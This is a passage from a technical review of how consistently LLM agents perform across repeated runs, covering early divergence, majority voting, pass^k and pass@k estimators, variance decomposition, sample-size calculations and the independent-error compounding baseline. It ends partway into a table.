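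Runs often diverge early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 60% of first divergences between runs came within the first two steps. But even the harder tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge. In Mehta's experiment on HotpotQA, where runs averaged four to five steps, Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

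An early split between runs predicts failure poorly. Mehta measured how often pairs of runs agreed on their actions at step 2 and used this to predict whether the most common final answer would be correct. The AUROC was 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. Measures based on complete runs did better, at 0.62 to 0.78.

In Mehta's results, the step at which Llama's runs split only weakly predicts whether its answers are right. Llama got 71.7% of questions right when its runs split by step 2 and 85.8% when they split later. With half of the questions in each group, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6.

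The figures for step 2 also appear to use two definitions of a matching action. If Claude's runs had diverged on only 4–6% of questions, its pairs of runs would have agreed about 94% of the time or more, but Mehta reports 74%. Perhaps only one comparison includes the wording of the search.

Ma and colleagues give an example of runs that diverged harmlessly. Qwen3.8-27B had to find a salt shaker in a simulated kitchen and put it on a cabinet. Five of its ten runs began by looking around and the other five went straight to the first countertop, so only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of runs (44%) had the same first action. All ten runs later reached the second countertop in the same state, took identical actions from there and succeeded.

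In customer-service tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement on the first action typically predicted success no better than chance, because the agent usually opens with a message to the customer. They also froze airline conversations partway through and sampled gpt-4o-mini's next action several times. Agreement among those samples predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Comparing complete runs predicted it better, so much of the information about failure apparently emerges later, as the agent acts and receives replies.

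This is compatible with the early losses that Shen and colleagues found by forking failed runs. They searched for the step that did the most damage, while agreement at step 2 measures only whether runs made the same choice. Different choices may be equally good or bad.

### Consistent failure and majority voting

Agreement between runs is misleading when an agent makes the same mistake every time. On 5.5–10% of the HotpotQA questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two distinct sequences and the most common answer was wrong. Such questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Some answers, such as "Pasek and Paul", were marked wrong only because of how they were graded, but a single annotator judged about 70% of the cases among hard questions to be real errors.

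Majority voting cannot correct a mistake that most runs share. If each run is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the majority of three runs is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting raises the success rate on a question from 70% to 78%, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on a harder one. It changes nothing if the agent is always right or always wrong. On the 200 questions, taking the majority of three runs raised the success rate by between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points over a single run. With ten runs, Llama gained 4.4 points and Gemini lost 0.4.

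Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a bad path. That may be right, but the gains would also be small if voting helped on some questions and hurt on others, whatever caused the mistakes.

Agreement worked better as a filter. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama were right 87–88% of the time, but the filter accepted an answer for only 54–62% of questions. For Gemini, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 73.4%.

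Coding agents can be consistently wrong on a much larger share of tasks. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The paper calls a task a "silent semantic failure" when the agent submits a patch in all five runs and none of them passes the tests, so checking only whether the agent finished would not reveal the problem. This happened on 33 tasks with Llama 4 Maverick, 19 with GPT-5, 7 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

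Mehta argues that the agent misreads the issue in the same way each time, citing the finding that the five failed patches for a task were far more alike than patches for different tasks (a textual similarity of 0.27 against 0.01 for GPT-5). This is weak evidence because patches for the same bug tend to edit the same code. GPT-5's patches for the same task had an average similarity of 0.29 across all tasks, apparently on the same scale, so its failed patches were not unusually alike. The results are better evidence that some tasks mislead many models, since seven tasks were silent failures for at least three of the four models, and eight tasks were not solved by any model in any run.

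The coding study also compared how consistent runs were in their number of steps, their commands and their submitted patches. Variation in the number of steps had almost no correlation with variation in the commands (r = 0.14) and none with variation in the patches. Claude had the most consistent step counts and the least similar patches, yet it solved the most tasks, with 65% of its runs passing. Many of its differing patches must therefore have been correct.

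Training an agent to be consistent can reinforce its failures. Abichandani and colleagues measure disagreement by meaning and add it up over the rest of the run:

U(s) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ · d(a_t, a′_t) ]

Here a_t and a′_t are the actions of two independent runs that start from the same state s. The value of d is 0 if the two actions are equivalent in meaning, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The factor γ, which is below 1, gives later disagreements less weight. A neural network learns to estimate U so that it can score a run before the run ends. However, the formula pairs actions by turn number, so an extra step in one run can still misalign two otherwise similar runs.

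The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward for low values of U. Measured disagreement fell from 0.67 to 0.32 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, but stayed at about 0.87 on τ²-bench. On one τ²-bench task, the trained agent's results varied less than before because it failed more often, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The tests covered only eight tasks per benchmark, with eight runs each.

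### Causes of variation in computer use

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate three possible causes of inconsistent results: randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan. It uses OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software, and compares the success rate of a single run with the share of tasks an agent solved in all three runs.

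To remove the model's own randomness, they ran three smaller open models at temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference:

| Model | Usual sampling, one run | Usual sampling, all three | Deterministic, one run | Deterministic, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

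Deterministic inference helped two models and hurt the third, but the drop from one run to three hardly changed. It was 10 to 11 percentage points with the usual sampling and 8 to 13 points without it. If the inference was truly deterministic, the remaining variation must have come from the environment, for instance from screenshots taken at slightly different times. This suggests that the environment alone can cause much of the inconsistency in desktop tasks, although the comparison doesn't isolate the environment's share, because temperature 0 also changes which actions the model tends to take.

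The researchers also made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, and GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, though only Claude's decline was statistically significant. Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed.

Clearer instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grading program would check, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi.

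Single runs also succeeded more often, so part of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The drop from one run to three narrowed for GPT-5 (from 12 to 11 points) and Claude (from 9 to 6) but widened for Kimi (from 15 to 17). Unclear instructions caused many failures, but the experiment gives only mixed evidence that they caused the differences between runs.

To test the effect of changing plans, the researchers extracted a plan from earlier runs, using the true results to identify which runs had succeeded, and gave it to the agent for its next attempts. After two rounds, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. A plan that the three smaller models wrote before starting and reused in every run brought little consistent benefit, so the quality of the plan seems to matter more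 than using the same one each time.

### Newer models

Most of these studies that compare agents' actions used models from 2025 or early 2026. Results for the strongest models of late 2026 mostly show how scores vary and don't compare the agents' actions. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with partial credit, the standard deviation of a task's score over five runs averaged 7.3 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's overall benchmark score varied by only about 0.4 points from run to run, because random highs and lows on individual tasks cancelled out.

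Newer models also produce different results between runs under deterministic settings. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared pairs of runs at temperature 0 and found that 12.7% of tasks switched between pass and fail with GLM-5, and 11.5% with M2.7.

*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for examining how such differences arise in a company's document-search agent. The method classifies the first step where two runs differ according to whether the agent chose another tool or document collection, searched differently, reasoned differently or ran extra searches. It also pairs parallel searches by the similarity of their wording, so a change in their order alone does not count as a difference.

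## Metrics that require every run to succeed

A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to get every refund right, and an average success rate is a poor measure of that consistency. Researchers therefore also report pass^k ("pass hat k"), which counts a task as solved only if all k runs solve it. The older pass@k requires at least one success in k runs, which suits programming because automated tests can find a working program among many broken ones.

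Suppose an agent solves task i with probability p_i and its runs are independent. Over N tasks,

pass^k = (1/N) Σ_i p_i^k

pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

With k = 1, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds and the chance that all k succeed both equal the average success rate. As k grows, the first rises and the second falls. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, at least one of eight runs will almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all eight do is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

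### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

The true p_i is unknown, so researchers run each task n times and count its successes, c. The estimates are then

pass^k ≈ average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first ratio is the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n, in which every run succeeded. Any particular group succeeds throughout with probability p^k, so the expected value of the ratio is also p^k. In other words, the estimate is unbiased.

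A simpler method is to calculate (c/n)^k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this estimate is too high on average. It amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same successful run several times. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, ten runs and k = 8, this method gives 28.7% on average, while the correct value is 16.8%.

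Even the unbiased estimate is very rough for a single task. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which they interpret as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. The estimate can take only four values here:

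| Successes in 10 runs | Probability if the true rate is 80% | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

The probability-weighted average of these values is 16.8%, as it should be, but a single estimate is close to that only when exactly nine runs succeed, which happens 27% of the time. The estimate becomes useful only when averaged over many tasks.

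The same problem affects their experiment with a customer-support agent, which ran each task 16 times with each of several simulated personalities. On one task, checking whether a customer was eligible for a refund, success rates of 88–94% gave a pass^8 of 23–50%. The apparently large difference between personalities comes from one additional failed run, since 15 successes in 16 runs give a pass^8 of 50% and 14 give 23%.

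### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by GPT-4, and uses tools to change the database of a shop or an airline while following the company's rules. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent has given the customer all the required information. Every run of a task starts with the same database and customer instructions, so outcomes differ only because both models sample their messages. The metric therefore reflects variation in the simulated customer as well as in the agent.

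GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of the 115 retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. It solved about 35% of the 50 airline tasks in a single run. A later audit found errors in 24 of those 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Such errors can distort pass^k, because an agent that does the right thing fails every time if the answer key is wrong.

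The benchmark has since become harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has to use tools, for example to change a setting on a phone. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and for some of the tools it needs. These tasks require 9.5 tool calls on average.

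In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best single-run success rate (pass^1), at 25.5%. Its pass^4 was 9.3%, according to *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark. GPT-5.5 later reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that, after one success, the next three runs of the same task also succeed. That chance rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5. The improvement may not be due entirely to the model, because GPT-5.5 also ran at a higher reasoning setting and could choose among several search methods.

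Single-run scores have continued to rise. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, but it lists no pass^k scores.

Other 2026 benchmarks also show large gaps between pass@k and pass^k. *E-Bench* (2026) requires exact changes to the data of realistic software products. Kimi-K3 solved 73.8% of the tasks in an average run, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 83.0% and a pass^3 of 57.6%. On *T1-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 31B had the highest pass@k (61.3%) and pass^k (41.1%), even though Claude Opus 4.6 made more accurate individual tool calls.

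Reporting both pass@k and pass^k can help show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 simulated business tasks. Training raised the average success rate in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Pass^k rose, but pass@5 did not improve significantly and pass@20 hardly changed. Training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

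A higher average doesn't guarantee a higher pass^k. In the original banking results, the highest pass^4 was 13.4%, so at least one configuration scored higher than GPT-5.2 on pass^4 but not on single runs.

### Why the average success rate does not determine pass^k

Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Otherwise, the result is too low.

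To see why, let m be the average of the p_i. For k ≥ 2, the curve x^k bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at m:

p_i^k ≥ m^k + k m^(k−1) (p_i − m)

Now average both sides over all tasks. The differences p_i − m average to zero, which leaves

pass^k ≥ m^k

If m is above zero, the tangent touches the curve only at m, so the two sides are equal only if every p_i equals m. Since p_i^k is never larger than p_i, pass^k cannot exceed pass^1, and the two are equal only if the agent solves each task either always or never. The tangent argument, applied to the failure probabilities 1 − p_i, shows that pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − m)^k.

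The gap between the power rule and reality can be enormous, as two agents from the 60,000-run study by Bjarnason and colleagues show:

| | DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 on nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass^5, if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| pass^5, measured | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass@5, if all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| pass@5, measured | 52.9% | 76.2% |

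DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 is about 30 times what the power rule gives because the tasks differ in difficulty, not because the agent is surprisingly reliable. Suppose an agent solves each of a benchmark's two tasks half the time. Its pass^5 is 3%. On a benchmark with one task that it always solves and one that it never solves, the same agent has the same average score but a pass^5 of 50%.

Differences between tasks also complicate comparisons between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues see Devstral-2's narrower gap between pass@5 and pass^5 as a sign that stronger models use more consistent strategies. But these metrics measure only outcomes, and a strong agent will show a narrow gap on any benchmark with many tasks that are easy for it.

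Comparing agents with similar averages on the same tasks is more informative. At temperature 0 on R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks in a single run, about the same as DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved by 24.9 percentage points for Devstral-2 and 18.5 for DeepSWE-preview. Devstral-2 therefore succeeded on more tasks, but less reliably on each.

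### Separating run-to-run variance from differences between tasks

The first two values of pass^k are enough to separate the two kinds of variation. For one task, the run-to-run variance is p(1 − p), or p − p². Averaged over tasks, p becomes pass^1 and p² becomes pass^2, so

average run-to-run variance = pass^1 − pass^2

The between-task variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p:

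between-task variance = pass^2 − (pass^1)²

The two variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. With only one run of each task, we can estimate only this total. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, and n is at least two, c(n − c) / [n(n − 1)] is an unbiased estimate of its run-to-run variance.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs of the task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected share of tasks on which two runs of the benchmark disagree is twice the run-to-run variance. The gain from allowing a second attempt, pass@2 − pass@1, equals the drop from requiring a second success, pass^1 − pass^2. pass^2 can also help test whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far, really changes during a task.

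Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, express the split as a single number, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the between-task share of the total variance:

ICC = [pass^2 − m²] / [m − m²]

An ICC of 0 means that all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and an ICC of 1 means that repeated runs of a task always give the same result. Across models, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on the general-assistant tasks of GAIA, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. Differences between runs of the same task therefore accounted for about 23% to 70% of the variance on GAIA.

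Rabanser and colleagues instead calculate outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. It is 1 for a task with a fixed result and 0 for a task that the agent solves half the time. Because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), it is the run-to-run variance on another scale:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2)

Four invented agents show how the measures differ:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^5 | pass@5 | Run-to-run variance | ICC | Outcome consistency |
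|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 60% of the time | 60% | 8% | 99% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Solves half the tasks 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 30% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never solves any task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined | 1 |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an accuracy gain from replacing a component only if the ICC also improves. That rule can reject a clear improvement. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, but after the replacement it solves each task 95% of the time. The ICC falls from 1 to 0, even though pass^5 rises from 50% to 77%.

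Outcome consistency has a different weakness in that it tends to be too high when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues calculated it from the success rate over five runs per task. With that method, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs often come out lopsided by chance. Even with this upward bias, they found low outcome consistency in all 15 models.

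On GAIA, consistency mostly rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder, although the researchers had expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. The formula may explain why. If a strong agent's success rate drops from 95% to 60% on harder tasks, its results become less consistent because the rate is closer to one half. If a weak agent's rate drops from 40% to 10%, its results become more consistent because it now fails nearly every time.

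### Why benchmark scores are steadier than single tasks

The overall score of one benchmark run is the average of N task results. If the results on different tasks are independent, its standard deviation is

√[(pass^1 − pass^2) / N]

With 500 tasks, this cannot be more than 2.2 percentage points, even if the agent solves every task exactly half the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times. The standard deviation of the overall score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, depending on the configuration, and the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Chance would produce gaps of about this size, since the highest and lowest of ten normally distributed scores are typically about three standard deviations apart.

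Results on individual tasks changed far more often. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five runs include both a success and a failure. This share was 37% for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym and 27% for Devstral-2 on nano-agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for a GPT-5 agent on OSWorld's desktop tasks, so the agent had mixed results on about 42% of them.

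These changes mostly cancel out in the overall score. DeepSWE-preview's score on R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies an average run-to-run variance of about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, per task. Two runs would then disagree on about 22% of tasks, or 110 of the 500. If 58 of those go from failure to success and 52 go the other way, the score rises by only 1.2 points. The estimate suggests an ICC of about 0.5, within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on other benchmarks, but it is rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten runs.

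To check whether a change in an agent or its environment really matters, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues follow individual tasks. They count the tasks that become reliably solved (b) and those that stop being reliably solved (c), and calculate McNemar's statistic:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the test of cosmetic desktop changes, GPT-5 had a net loss of ten reliably solved tasks. The loss was not significant, so more than 26 tasks must have changed status.

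### What the metrics leave out

An agent that never succeeds scores perfectly on both run-to-run variance and outcome consistency, so these measures mean little without the success rate. The metric pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

Deterministic software can still make pass^k overstate an agent's reliability. If every run of a task is identical, pass^k equals pass^1 for any k, even if a slightly different request would make the agent fail.

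pass^k also doesn't show where in a run the trouble began. An agent that misreads the request at the first step and one that sends the wrong form at the last step both simply fail. Agarwal and colleagues tried to locate weak points by saving a simulation at intermediate stages and continuing eight times from each. For the refund-eligibility task, only three of the eight continuations from the first stage succeeded, with a 95% interval of 14% to 69%.

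That result is hard to reconcile with the 88–94% success rate in complete runs of the same task. If every run passes through this stage, the average chance of success from that point must be about 90%. The saved state may have been unusually unfavourable, or the restored simulation may have differed from the original.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on what the runs are for. To compare the average success rates of two agents on the same benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues use

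n ≥ 2 [(z_(α/2) + z_β) σ / Δ]²

Here n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation of the overall score, and Δ is the difference to detect. The two z values are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Over the standard deviations that they observed, the formula gives:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
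|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Many papers report improvements of two or three points based on one run per agent. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so two equally good agents will often score two or three points apart.

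Smaller benchmarks need more runs. If an agent had the same average run-to-run variance of 0.11 on the 97 banking tasks, σ would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 46 runs per agent instead of nine. Either way, each agent would make roughly 4,500 task attempts in total.

More runs cannot show whether a result will hold on other tasks. If the benchmark is a random sample of N tasks from a larger population, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score over n runs as

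between-task variance / N + run-to-run variance / (nN)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gives 2.5 points, and that figure keeps shrinking with more runs even though the benchmark still has only 20 tasks.

Estimating pass^k takes at least k runs per task, and preferably more. For a task with a true success rate of 80%, the estimate of pass^8 has a standard deviation of 37 points with eight runs, 30 with ten and 18 with twenty. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces these to 3.7, 3.0 and 1.8 points. Ten runs per task can give a reasonable estimate of pass^8 for a whole benchmark, but not for any single task.

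## What per-step error rates predict if errors are independent

If errors are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Researchers compare this prediction, called the independent-error baseline, with how success actually falls as tasks get longer. Engineers use the same formula for machines in which every part has to work.

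### The formula and its premises

For a task of T steps, the baseline assumes that:

1. every step is necessary, so the agent cannot skip one or find a way around it
2. the agent never recovers from a wrong step
3. errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely
4. every step goes wrong with the same probability e

Under the first two premises, a run succeeds only if all T steps are correct. Independence allows us to multiply the probabilities of the individual steps, and the constant rate makes every factor equal to 1 − e:

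P(success) = (1 − e)^T

With a per-step error rate of e = 1%, the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives this example but treats the formula only as a baseline, because real agents recover from errors and their errors depend on one another. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, likewise treats independent compounding as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law.

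### How a small gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon

The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting (1 − e)^T equal to s and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

For small e this is close to −ln(s)/e, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon:

| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
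|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that the agent can complete half the time, but the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps.

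They gave models a list of words, each standing for a number, and found the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time in one reply. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the baseline holds for this task, the two models were right on about 99.99% and 99.95% of the individual steps, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in per-step accuracy led to a fivefold difference in list length.

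The table also shows that, at any per-step error rate, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about 1/69 as long as those it completes 50% of the time.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time, are "doomed". In his slides for *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n. He calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

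LeCun has acknowledged the premise of independence. In an interview, available as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called it "a very strong assumption". But the argument needs less than independence. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of an answer or a run without errors is always

P(no errors) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

Here h_t is the hazard, the probability that step t is wrong given that all earlier steps were right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to derive a product bound without assuming independence. If the hazard never falls below some positive minimum, the chance of an error-free answer shrinks at least exponentially with the number of steps, however the errors depend on one another. A successful reply to LeCun therefore has to show that the hazard keeps falling,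 that it is too low to matter at practical lengths, or that models can recover from errors.

One reply concerns what counts as an error. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the criticism formally for a problem with a single correct response, but most questions have many acceptable answers. The forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text can drift away from what a model saw in training and still be coherent and true. LeCun's definition already allows for many correct answers, so this doesn't refute the formula, but it means e can be much smaller than the rate at which a model departs from a reference text.

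Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant rate. They distinguish k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the remaining n − k, which the surrounding text largely determines:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, the probability of success then declines as a power of n, much more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, the probability levels off.

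The paper acknowledges that it does not fit the model to data. Its evidence that k, the number of key tokens, grows slowly with text length n is also weak. It cites a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and it predicts that this share will be stable. But if the share is stable, k grows in proportion to n, and the decline is still exponential, only at a lower rate.

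Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people use. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which a system that goes off track has some chance of getting back on track at each step, for example because a proof checker rejected its last attempt. Recovery seems to be the most important objection to applying the formula to agents, since they can run tests and undo their edits.

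### Outcome variance rises and then falls

The baseline also predicts how much outcomes vary between runs of the same task. Substituting p = (1 − e)^T into the run-to-run variance, p(1 − p), gives

variance = (1 − e)^T · [1 − (1 − e)^T]

With e = 1%, the variance is 0.09 at 10 steps, where nearly every run succeeds. It peaks at 0.25 at 69 steps, where half the runs succeed, and falls to 0.05 at 300 steps, where nearly all fail. The variance changes even though the agent is as likely to err at step 300 as at step 1. So a finding that variance grew with task length is not by itself evidence that early differences grow or that errors make later errors more likely.

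The variance is largest where p = ½, at about 0.69/e steps. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) places the maximum at 1/e steps, or 100 steps for an error rate of 1%, but its formula gives the probability of exactly one error, which peaks there. The mistake makes little numerical difference, because the variance at 100 steps is 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25.

As tasks get longer, the variance in success across runs can rise for one agent and fall for another. Between 50 and 200 steps, it rises from 0.05 to 0.15 for an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step, because the agent fails on more runs. Over the same range, it falls from 0.23 to 0.02 for an agent with a 2% error rate, because by 200 steps that agent fails on almost every run.

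### Errors that cluster in some runs

Let X_t be 1 if step t is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose for now that the run continues after a mistake. Each X_t has variance e(1 − e), so if errors are independent, the number of errors in a run of T steps has variance Te(1 − e). Unlike the variance of the outcome, this grows in proportion to T.

If every pair of steps has correlation r, each of the T(T − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r·e(1 − e), and the variance of the total becomes

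Te(1 − e) · [1 + (T − 1)r]

Even a weak correlation between errors makes the number of errors vary much more across long runs. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, a run contains one error on average, whatever the correlation. But the variance in the number of errors is 0.99 if errors are independent and 5.9 if the correlation between each pair of steps is 0.05. With the higher variance, more runs contain many errors, and others contain fewer, which keeps the average the same.

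If a single error ruins the task, clustered errors don't make long tasks fail more often, because the run has already failed by the time a confused agent makes further errors. Khanal and colleagues nevertheless attribute declines faster than the baseline to positively correlated errors, on the grounds that a confused agent tends to stay confused.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50% when both succeed on heads, and zero when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

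The same thing happens over many steps when some runs are more error-prone than others, perhaps because the agent chose a better plan in some of them. Suppose half the runs never err and the other half err at 2% of steps. The average rate is 1%, but long tasks succeed much more often than if every run erred at 1%:

| Steps | Success, all runs at 1% | Variance | Success, half at 0% and half at 2% | Variance |
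|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 | 91% | 0.08 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.23 | 57% | 0.25 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.25 |

The correlation between steps is only about 0.01 here. For a given average error rate per step, lasting differences between runs always raise the chance of a flawless run, for the same reason that pass^k exceeds the average success rate raised to the power k. Pairwise correlation alone doesn't guarantee this for more than two steps. Self-conditioning, in which a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. It can lower the success rate if the agent would otherwise have recovered from that mistake.

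The hazard also falls in the mixed example, although no run's own error rate changes. The chance of a mistake at the next step starts at 1%. After 100 steps, 88% of the runs that have made no mistakes belong to the half that never errs, so the chance drops to 0.23%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks can also make runs seem to become more reliable as they go on.

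Success can fall faster than the baseline only if some hazards are higher than e. For example, if the hazard rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 2% at the hundredth, 22% of runs survive 100 steps, compared with 37% at a constant 1%. So if every step is necessary and the agent can't recover from errors, a faster decline requires error rates that rise with length, and clustering alone is not enough to cause it. The error rate may rise within a run, or longer tasks may contain harder steps from the start.

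### How real tasks depart from the premises

Most departures make success more likely than the baseline predicts:

| Premise | What breaks it | Success compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
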